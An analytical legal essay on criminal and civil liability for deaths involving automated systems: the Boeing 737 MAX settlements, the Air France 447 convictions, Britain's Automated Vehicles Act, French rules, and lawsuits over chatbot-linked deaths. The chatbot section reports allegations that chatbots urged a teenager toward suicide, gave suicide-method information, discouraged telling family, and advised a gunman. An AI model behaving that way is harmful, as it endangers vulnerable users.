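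A homicide charge over the second crash would have been stronger than one over the first. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing knew what MCAS could do when a sensor was faulty and started working on a fix, but the aircraft kept flying for more than four months. Boeing could have answered that the regulator knew the danger too. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it did not ground the aircraft until after the Ethiopian crash.

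### Three deals and a dismissal

Boeing and the Justice Department tried to settle the fraud charge three times.

| | 2021 deferred prosecution agreement | 2024 plea agreement | 2025 non-prosecution agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| Total criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $487.2 million | $487.2 million, including the $243.6 million already paid |
| Compensation for families | $500 million | For the judge to decide | A further $444.5 million |
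| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion | None | None |
| Minimum spending on compliance and safety | None specified | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside supervision | None, but Boeing reported to prosecutors | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
| Outcome | Boeing broke it | The judge rejected it | The judge dismissed the charge |

About 70% of the money in the 2021 agreement was for airlines that had lost the use of their aircraft. The criminal penalty equalled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, so on its own it only took away the profit from the crime. Prosecutors decided Boeing did not need an independent monitor, partly because the misconduct was not widespread and senior management had not facilitated it.

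In May 2024 US prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 deferred prosecution agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) replaced the monitor with a consultant. The deal's $1.1 billion consisted of a new fine of $243.6 million, compensation, and money Boeing had to spend on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes. The appeal court later described the full $1.1 billion as fines.

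O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he plainly disapproved of the deal. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he wrote that it "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. But precedent allowed him to refuse the dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given inadequate reasons or violated the families' rights, and he found they had done none of these.

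Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), decided on 31 March, held that prosecutors had consulted them properly about the 2025 agreement and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The court also refused to consider the 2021 agreement, which prosecutors had negotiated without consulting the families, because that agreement had stopped binding anyone when Boeing broke it. In 2023, the same court had called a challenge to the 2021 agreement premature. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by a lawyer for the families, objects that the court first treated their challenge as too early and then as too late. The complaint is fair, especially as Boeing's own breach made the challenge too late. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its decision took effect on 18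 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

In the criminal case's one finding about the deaths, O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" the families, which made them crime victims with a right to be consulted. Because he applied a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, the ruling does not show that a homicide charge would have succeeded, but it suggests that prosecutors might have been able to prove causation.

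Each victim's estate is due an equal share of the $444.5 million, or about $1.28 million. Payments were about to begin in September, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026). The families can still sue, and civil juries may award much more. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports an award of more than 22 times one share to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight.

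### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had written the message about lying to the regulators. His October 2021 indictment contained two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications). O'Connor dismissed the aircraft-part counts, and a jury acquitted Forkner of the rest in March 2022.

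Forkner's main defence was that he was a scapegoat for failures throughout Boeing. Madeleine Elish's theory of the moral crumple zone predicts that people like him will take the blame when a complex system fails, but the jury acquitted him. Boeing's confession could not determine whether he was guilty, because he had not agreed to it and he faced different charges. Boeing also had business reasons to settle that he did not share.

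The Justice Department later cited Forkner's acquittal as evidence that taking Boeing to trial would be risky. O'Connor disagreed, because Forkner had defended himself by blaming Boeing's culture, a defence that would be hard for Boeing to use.

Prosecutors would have had a better chance of convicting someone more senior if they had found an order to mislead the Aircraft Evaluation Group. The closest thing in Boeing's statement of facts is a November 2016 email in which Forkner mentioned a directive "to not create any differences" from the previous 737. The email shows that the pressure came from above, but keeping two aircraft similar is a legitimate commercial aim, and Forkner did not say in it that anyone had told him to lie.

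### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stopped producing enough lift, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's crash investigators focused mainly on the crew's mistakes, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

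Airbus and Air France faced charges of involuntary homicide, which French law defines more broadly than Indiana defined reckless homicide. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) lists carelessness, inattention and negligence among the kinds of fault that suffice. An individual who causes a death only indirectly must have committed a more serious fault, but ordinary negligence is enough for a company. The standard of fault for Airbus was therefore much like that for a British motorist charged with causing death by careless driving.

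Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, a higher court revived it in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court found the companies had been careless but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. A probable link was not enough for a conviction. The court did hold them liable in civil law, because their faults had deprived the victims of a chance of survival.

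Prosecutors appealed, although they had themselves asked for acquittals at the trial. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) sets out what they had done wrong:

- Airbus classified the failure of the probes as "major" when a classification of "dangerous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to pass on what it knew to airlines.
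- It had not provided a cockpit message explaining the failure, or introduced a suitable procedure for recovering from a stall.
- Air France trained its crews inadequately and did not respond effectively when they reported iced-up probes in 2008 and 2009.

The court held that each fault had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that led to the deaths. It rejected the defence that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash.

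The trial court seems to have required certainty that the crash would not have happened without the companies' faults, which is almost impossible to prove when it depends on how three dead pilots would have behaved. The appeal court seems to have asked instead whether the faults had helped to put the pilots in a situation they could not handle. That seems a better test for accidents involving automated machines, because training and warnings are meant to prevent human mistakes. If those mistakes always broke the causal link, a manufacturer could never be guilty of failing to prevent them.

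The appeal court's answer still involves some guesswork. It said the missing stall procedure would have allowed the crew to react correctly, and noted experts' evidence that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. This shows that a crew could have saved the aircraft, but doesn't establish that this crew would have done so. The court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with its finding that they contributed indirectly, which implies that something else contributed directly.

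The earlier reports of iced-up probes showed that the companies had received specific warnings and had time to act on them. Cosentino had lacked evidence of this kind. The reports would have been less useful if the offence had required recklessness, because Airbus had assessed the danger and rated it too low, rather than recognising it and carrying on.

The court fined Airbus and Air France €225,000 each, the maximum, which is less than €1,000 for each person who died. Insurance Journal's report calls this a few minutes' revenue, though the families said the companies' reputations were at stake. Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, in *AF447 Flight* (2026), and Air France said it would appeal too. If they succeed, there could be a third trial, more than 17 years after the crash.

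In September 2026 a Paris court also convicted Swiftair, a Spanish airline whose aircraft crashed in the Sahel in 2014 while on charter to Air Algérie, and imposed the same maximum fine, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). France can prosecute such cases when French citizens are among the dead. Eight Americans died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, so a similar rule in the United States would have removed the jurisdictional obstacle to charging Boeing with manslaughter over that crash.

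## Laws that reassign criminal liability: Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and France's rules

If a driverless car kills someone in California or Texas, prosecutors will have to apply homicide laws written for people. Britain and France have changed their laws in advance so that the person in the driving seat is not normally criminally liable for driving done by software. France lets prosecutors charge the manufacturer over the death itself, while Britain's new offences mainly punish companies that mislead the government about safety.

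Britain's rules are in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Parliament based much of the Act on *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the two public bodies that recommend changes to British law.

### The person in the driving seat

The Act protects people only in vehicles that the transport secretary has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. A car with driver assistance fails that test, so Kevin Aziz Riad, the Tesla driver in Gardena, would still have been the driver under British law.

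A "user-in-charge" is someone sitting where they could control an authorised car while its system is driving. Under section 47, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the man who glanced at the shop front had been a user-in-charge reading email on the car's screen, he would not be guilty of causing the woman's death by careless driving.

Some of this protection continues after the user takes the wheel. In the Law Commissions' example, a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and the user takes over but cannot avoid a collision. The Commissions first proposed a defence only for drivers who "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council, which represents barristers, objected that this was too strict, and other respondents pointed out that a person who has just looked up from something else will drive worse than one who was already concentrating.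 Under the Act, the user is liable only if his driving after taking over falls below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

Section 48 limits the immunity, most importantly through the "transition demand", a request from the car for the user to take over within a set period. The period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, give another alert when time runs out, and handle the situation safely if the user does nothing.

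Once the period ends, the user is liable as a driver, even if he has not touched the wheel. The Law Commissions expected early systems to respond to an unanswered request by stopping gradually in their lane. On a motorway, the user could then be guilty of stopping illegally, or possibly of dangerous driving. But he keeps his immunity if the offence results from the car failing to handle the situation as its authorisation requires.

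A user who has a heart attack must rely on the general criminal law, which is confusing in England. One diabetic defendant who took insulin without eating could plead automatism, which leads to an acquittal, but another who had not taken his insulin had to plead insanity.

| What happens | Is the user-in-charge liable? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | No |
| The user ignores a transition demand and the car then commits an offence | Usually |
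| The user is drunk, unlicensed or uninsured | Yes |
| A child in the car is not wearing a seat belt | Yes |
| The user gets out and leaves the car parked illegally | Yes |
| The car enters a toll road and nobody pays | Yes |
| The user tampers with the car so that the system works where it is not authorised, and it then runs a red light | Yes |

The Law Commissions' example of tampering is a user aiming a hairdryer at a temperature sensor so that the car will drive itself in freezing weather. They also wanted to ban users from sleeping or using a handheld phone, at least at first, because nobody yet knows how well people respond to transition demands.

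A user who claims the immunity has to prove that the system was driving and that any transition period had not ended. This will usually require the car's data, which the company will often hold. The Act lets the government require companies to share data with public authorities and insurers, which could prevent a dispute like the one over Michael Butler's Tesla in Katy.

### Unsafe loads and empty cars

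A user-in-charge still has to make sure the car is fit to use. Section 54 creates an offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state, if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the system was switched on. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle's state causes a death. Someone who sets off with a badly tied ladder on the roof could face a life sentence if it falls off and kills a cyclist, even though the same person is immune if the car hits the cyclist because of how the software drove.

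Previously, prosecutors would have charged this as dangerous driving. In a 1986 case, a court convicted a driver of causing death by reckless driving after an unsecured load fell from his trailer and killed a pedestrian. The Law Commissions wanted a separate offence so that the government could tell users plainly that they would not be guilty of dangerous driving while the system was driving.

Section 53 makes it an offence to use a car with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised system is driving and a licensed company oversees the journey. An owner who sends his car home empty without meeting these conditions could face two years in prison, or life if it kills someone on the way. He has a defence if he did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the journey broke these rules. The section does not expressly require prosecutors to show that the car drove badly.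 In *R v Hughes*, the UK Supreme Court read a similar requirement into the offence of causing death while uninsured, so it may do the same here.

### The companies that take the driver's place

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which could be the manufacturer, the software developer or a joint venture between them. This company is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If a vehicle can travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company can do both jobs, as Waymo probably would.

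The operator's staff do not have to watch the road, but they must respond when a car breaks down, crashes or sends a request for help. The Scottish Law Commission, in a summary of the joint report, warns that many cars may need help at once, and cites the flash floods, petrol queues and motorway protests of 2021. An operator that employs enough people for an average day may therefore have too few during such events.

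When a car drives carelessly, it commits a "traffic infraction", and neither company is guilty of careless driving. An infraction is anything the car does that would be an offence if a person had been in control, assuming that nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. The transport secretary can suspend the car's authorisation after a single infraction. The government can also fine the company or order it to fix the problem. As in California, the main sanction is the loss of permission to operate. A user keeps his immunity after a suspension if he could not reasonably have known about it.

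### The duty of candour

The main new crimes for companies concern the information they give the government. The Law Commissions call this a duty of candour. Section 24 contains three offences:

- Giving the government false or misleading information that is relevant to safety.
- Failing to provide safety information that the government has required.
- Destroying, suppressing or altering such information to prevent the government from receiving an accurate account.

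Information is relevant if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The first two offences apply to companies that hold or are seeking one of the two roles, and prosecutors do not have to prove the company meant to mislead anyone. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone can commit the third offence, but it requires intent. The maximum sentence for each offence is five years in prison.

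Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years if someone is killed or seriously injured. Prosecutors must show that complete and accurate information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind then caused the death or injury. They do not have to show that the government would have kept the car off the road if it had known. The accused has a defence if the concealment no longer had a significant effect on the risk by the time of the crash.

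Suppose a fictional company, Calder, finds that glare on wet nights hid pedestrians from its car's camera in 14 of 200 test runs. Its head of safety tells the engineers to leave those runs out of the report to the government. A colleague whom Calder has nominated as responsible for the information signs the report without asking to see the test logs. The government authorises the car. Eight months later, on a wet night, one of Calder's cars fails to detect a man crossing the road and kills him.

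| Who | Basis of liability | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Calder | It gave misleading safety information, and the hidden results revealed a greater risk of this kind of crash | Guilty under sections 24 and 25; an unlimited fine |
| Nominated individual | Held that role when Calder committed the section 24 offence | Guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions, which is unlikely because they never asked for the logs |
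| Head of safety | A senior manager who consented to the offence | Guilty |
| An engineer who deleted the logs to keep them from the government | Destroyed required information with intent | Guilty |
| The car's owner, reading email | None | Immune under section 47 |

The nominated individual and the head of safety are each treated as having committed the section 24 offence, so they also appear to face the 14-year maximum. A manager who knew about the omission and said nothing could also be guilty, because the rule covers managers who "connive" as well as those who consent.

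If the car had hit the man on a dry afternoon, for an unrelated reason, Calder would be guilty only of the basic offence, not the aggravated one in section 25. If the glare had made the car hit a tree at night and kill its passengers, section 25 would probably still apply, even though the tests involved pedestrians. The Law Commissions use a similar example. If Calder had fixed the camera in every car a month before the crash, it could argue that the concealment no longer mattered.

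### Why punish concealment and not the driving?

The Law Commissions wanted a "no-blame safety culture that learns from mistakes". They thought a company should not face prosecution just because a human driver would have been prosecuted for the same manoeuvre. Harsh penalties for every error might discourage innovation and give managers a reason to hide problems. But this approach works only if regulators hear about the mistakes, and they get most of their information from companies. Competitive pressure also gives companies a reason to leave out bad results.

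Boeing's case is a good argument for this approach, since American prosecutors charged the company with deception but not over the deaths. A law like section 25 for aircraft could have let them cover both in one charge, provided they could show that full information would have revealed a greater risk of that kind of crash.

Of the 73 people and organisations that responded to the Law Commissions' question about the proposals, 49 agreed, 23 gave other answers and one disagreed. Several developers and lawyers still had serious objections.

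One objection was that the aggravated offence makes punishment depend on luck. Five AI, a software developer, thought punishment should reflect the risk a company had created and not one unlucky result. The Bar Council conceded that higher penalties for bad outcomes were irrational, but called this "part of our natural human moral compass". The Law Commissions agreed that consequences matter to the public and wanted the victim to be central to the trial. They also feared that, without the aggravated offence, prosecutors would come under pressure to charge manslaughter, which gives juries a lot of discretion.

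The role of luck is less troubling here than in Britain's offence of causing death by careless driving, because Calder had done something seriously wrong before anyone died. But the same offence covers a company that misleads the government by mistake and cannot prove that it took every reasonable precaution. Several companies therefore wanted the law to require prosecutors to prove knowledge or intent. The Law Commissions replied that only the company knows what checks it carried out, so it should have to produce the evidence.

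That answer is reasonable for a company facing a fine, but less convincing for the nominated individual, who could go to prison without proof that they knew anything was wrong. The court must also ignore the company's due diligence defence when deciding whether this person is guilty, so it could in theory convict the individual and acquit the company. A compliance employee could then become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. However, the individual must agree to the nomination, and can refuse to sign until they have seen the evidence.

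The Law Commissions did not want to punish junior staff just for going along with a deception, since they may fear losing their jobs. They also rejected a general duty to volunteer new safety information, because they thought a company would struggle to know when a suspicion was definite enough to report. They expected regulators to ask companies regularly whether they had any new concerns. A company that discovered a fault just after answering might be able to wait until the next request, which seems a serious weakness when a fault could kill someone within days. The government can reduce this weakness by including prompt reporting in the authorisation requirements.

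The larger gap concerns companies that are honest but careless. If Calder never tests its car on wet nights, it has no bad results to hide. If it discloses the glare and the government authorises the car anyway, it has not misled anyone. Prosecutors could still use the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, but they would have to prove a gross failure involving senior managers.

### How well must the software drive?

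Before the government can authorise any vehicle, both Houses of Parliament must approve a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads than Britain would have without them.

The Law Commissions had asked whether the standard should be a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident, or something better than the average driver. Of 89 responses, 24 favoured something better than the average driver, 22 favoured the competent and careful driver and five favoured the driver who does not cause an accident. The other 38 suggested variations or alternatives. The Law Commissions concluded that the choice was political and left it to ministers.

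The average is a low standard because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A fleet could match it while occasionally driving as badly as a drunk driver, and the public would have to accept the resulting deaths as normal. Supporters of a lower standard replied that cars only 5% or 10% safer than human drivers would still save lives, and that more people would die while waiting for better ones. This argument is strong if the safer cars replace average drivers, but weaker if they replace careful ones or protect passengers while putting cyclists at greater risk.

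In June 2026 the government published draft principles for consultation in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, not higher. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that requiring one would put Britain out of step with planned international rules and delay the benefits.

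The ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Comparisons with human drivers should use drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This imaginary driver is defined more precisely than the one British jurors have to picture in a trial for causing death by careless driving.

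The government would apply the standard in two ways. Before authorisation, it would test how a vehicle behaves, much as an examiner tests a learner driver. Afterwards, it must report every year on the safety of the whole self-driving fleet. The draft sets no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce reliable figures.

A rough calculation supports this. In 2024 there were 1,602 deaths on British roads over about 330 billion vehicle miles, or one for every 206 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover 50 million miles. At the average human rate, it would have about a 78% chance of going a year without a death, so a first year without one would be very weak evidence that the fleet was safer than average. It would need about 12 years without a death before statisticians could be 95% confident that it was. Injuries and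 minor crashes are more common, so statisticians could draw conclusions from them sooner.

The department says the principles could also help it decide whether a car drove acceptably in a particular collision and whether to penalise the company. The Act indirectly allows penalties for individual crashes too, because a car commits a traffic infraction if a person driving the same way would have been guilty of careless driving. A fleet could therefore lose its authorisation over one badly handled crossing, even if it was far safer overall than human drivers. The transport secretary has discretion, though, and suspending such a fleet could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

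### What is in force

The government plans to put the Act fully into effect in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. In June 2026, the official online edition of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still marked section 25 as "prospective", meaning it had never come into force. Until the government authorises a vehicle, nobody can be a user-in-charge, and a person at the controls of a car that steers itself has no immunity.

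Some parts take effect sooner. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, permits for automated passenger services have been legally available since 15 May 2026, though without the civil penalties for breaking their terms. From 7 January 2027, new regulations will restrict certain marketing terms for vehicles that are not authorised, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. If Britain had applied such a rule to Tesla's advertising, fewer drivers might have believed the car was driving itself.

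### France and Germany

France's 2021 ordinance also frees the driver from criminal responsibility for the car's manoeuvres while an automated system is in control. The driver must have switched the system on within its conditions of use, and must still respond to some events, such as an approaching emergency vehicle. The Law Commissions rejected a similar rule about conditions of use for Britain. They feared that manufacturers would write longer and longer lists of exceptions to shift blame onto users, who might have to decide whether rain was moderate or heavy. They preferred a system that cannot be switched on in conditions it is unable to handle.

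In France, the manufacturer must pay the fines for offences committed while the car is driving itself. It can also be guilty of involuntary homicide if its own fault caused a death during that time. Ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company under French law, as in the Airbus case, so prosecutors do not need to prove a lie or a gross failure. The table applies both countries' rules to Calder.

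| What Calder did | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Hid the glare, which then caused a death | Guilty of the aggravated candour offence | Probably guilty of involuntary homicide |
| Disclosed the glare, and the government authorised the car anyway | No candour offence; corporate manslaughter only if the failure was gross | Possibly guilty, if selling the car was still negligent |
| Never tested the car on wet nights | No candour offence unless it misled the government or withheld required information | Probably guilty if a careful company would have run the tests |
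| Hid the glare, but an unrelated and unavoidable event caused the death | Guilty of the basic offence only | Not guilty of homicide |

The French rule fits the harm better, because the man in the road is dead whether Calder was careless or lied. The British offences are easier to prove and can be used to punish a company before anyone dies. They also carry long prison sentences for managers, which may worry a large company more than a fine as small as the one Airbus received in Paris. A country could adopt both rules, but a company that expects a homicide charge for negligence may be less willing to tell regulators about its mistakes.

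Germany requires vehicles that drive without anyone at the controls to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre remotely but need not watch it constantly. The supervisor is an individual, whereas Britain's licensed operator is an organisation, so one employee is more likely to be blamed for a crash under the German system.

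## Deaths linked to chatbots

A chatbot produces only words, so it can contribute to a death only by influencing what someone does. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and in April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a mass shooting. No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer over a death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

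Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people exchange messages with fictional characters, whose replies come from a large language model. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on characters from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family, and saw a therapist who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after he asked one character what it would think if he could "come home" right then, and it urged him to.

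Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The court's *Order* (2025) assumes that the allegations were true, as courts must at that stage, so it does not establish that the app caused Sewell's death.

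The company argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why the comparison worked. She also cited Justice Barrett's doubt, in a 2024 social media case, about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. Conway left the question open, although Courthouse News reported that she had found that language models "are not speech".

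Courts have usually rejected claims of this kind. The company cited cases in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that Conway's ruling "misses the mark". *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech group FIRE, argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train a model, so its output conveys their expression.

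The older cases are only loosely comparable, because a record plays the same words to everyone, while a chatbot answers one person who may have just described a plan to die. FIRE's argument is also risky for developers, because the more a chatbot's messages count as the company's own speech, the easier it is to hold the company responsible for them.

Conway also held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design and not the ideas expressed in it. Garcia could therefore argue that the app failed to check users' ages and gave its characters human mannerisms. The distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply, because the mannerisms consist partly of words, such as "uhm". Conway also found that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

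The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on speech.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that Adam came to treat ChatGPT as his closest confidant, that it gave him information about suicide methods, and that it discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in. They claim that ChatGPT was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn users about it, and that the company was negligent in both respects.

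Their most specific allegations concern OpenAI's instructions for the model. In 2022 OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, it instead instructed the model to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. It also instructed the model not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" and instructed the model to take extra care. Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. That sequence fits his parents' theory, but his distress may have been growing for other reasons.

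The family also alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o sooner. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's claim that the company had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, the burden of that precaution was small, because OpenAI had already built the technology.

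OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says he had reported suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, since its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide.

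The terms of service are a weak defence to a claim of defective design, because a company can easily foresee that a distressed teenager will ignore them. Tesla was found liable in the Key Largo case even though the driver had ignored its warnings. Adam's history is a better defence, because it bears on whether he would have died anyway.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with about a dozen similar ones. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), he put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death.

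### Florida's criminal investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. Uthmeier alleges that the chatbot gave advice on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting. OpenAI says bot "not responsible"* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies its chatbot is responsible.

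The legal theory in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) is based on Florida law, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

That is true only of a person who wanted the shooting to happen. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a helper must have intended the crime, so an acquaintance who answered the same questions without knowing why Ikner was asking would not be guilty. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the plan, let alone supported it. Whether software can have intentions is a separate question. Manslaughter by culpable negligence, Florida's version of reckless killing, does not require intent, but prosecutors would have to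 show that OpenAI caused the deaths even though a gunman chose to kill.

The office's subpoenas are consistent with either theory. They demand OpenAI's policies on users who threaten themselves or others, its organisational charts on three dates, and a list of ChatGPT employees. A prosecutor would need these to find out who knew about a danger and whether that person was senior enough for the company to be guilty.

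In June 2026 Uthmeier also sued OpenAI and Altman in civil court. In the announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, his office accused them of suppressing internal safety warnings and confirmed that the criminal investigation was continuing. He has not announced any charges since. In September he proposed a law imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that he doubts whether existing law covers OpenAI, although he may just want heavier penalties.

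### Commonwealth v. Carter

A person can commit manslaughter with words. In July 2014 Conrad Roy, 18, killed himself in Massachusetts. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, then 17, had spent days pressing him by text message to do it. When he became frightened and stopped during the attempt, she told him over the phone to continue, and she did not call for help.

In 2017 a judge sitting without a jury convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced her to two and a half years, with 15 months to serve. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). In Massachusetts, the offence requires wanton or reckless conduct that causes a death. A defendant who knew the relevant facts can be guilty even if she did not recognise the danger, provided an ordinary person in her position would have recognised it.

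Causation was the hardest element, because a suicide is normally the victim's own free act. The trial judge found that Roy broke the chain of events himself when he stopped his attempt, and that Carter's instruction then restarted it. He did not convict her for the earlier messages alone. The appeal court agreed that her pressure had overcome Roy's will to live.

### Could a company be guilty of the same offence?

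If a chatbot had sent Roy the same messages, prosecutors would first have trouble identifying the company's conduct. Carter gave an instruction to someone she knew, whereas a company's employees build and release a model that generates the message months later. Corporate attribution rules treat employees' acts as the company's, but no established rule does the same for a model's output.

Prosecutors could instead rely on the company's decision to release the model or its failure to step in. The latter is closer to Carter's case, because the trial judge also blamed her for doing nothing after she had put Roy in danger. Conway's finding that Character Technologies had created a risk it could control would support a similar duty to act, though a civil duty is not automatically enough for criminal liability.

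Recklessness would be harder to prove. Carter knew that Roy was in the middle of an attempt, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have read Adam Raine's messages while he was alive. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline, but an automated score that no employee looks at resembles Uber's recordings of Rafaela Vasquez, which Uber apparently did not review before the crash. Such a score is evidence of poor monitoring rather than a conscious decision to ignore someone in danger. It could be evidence of recklessness if managers knew the system was identifying users at risk and chose not to act.

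Causation would depend on the conversation. Sewell's last exchange came moments before his death, but "come home" is ambiguous, and nothing in the court's account suggests that he had stopped an attempt and that the chatbot made him resume. Answering questions or expressing sympathy over several months is less like Carter's conduct than giving a direct command during an attempt. Prosecutors could have better evidence of what was said than they had against Carter, because a chatbot company may have a complete record. In her case, they had no recording of the crucial phone call and relied on her later description of it to a friend.

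OpenAI's causation defence is good, but Carter's case shows its limits. Roy had also attempted suicide before, and Carter had at times urged him to get help, but she was still convicted. More than 100 referrals to help would still be useful to OpenAI, because they make it harder to argue that ChatGPT overcame Adam's will. But his parents only have to prove that a defect or negligence contributed to his death.

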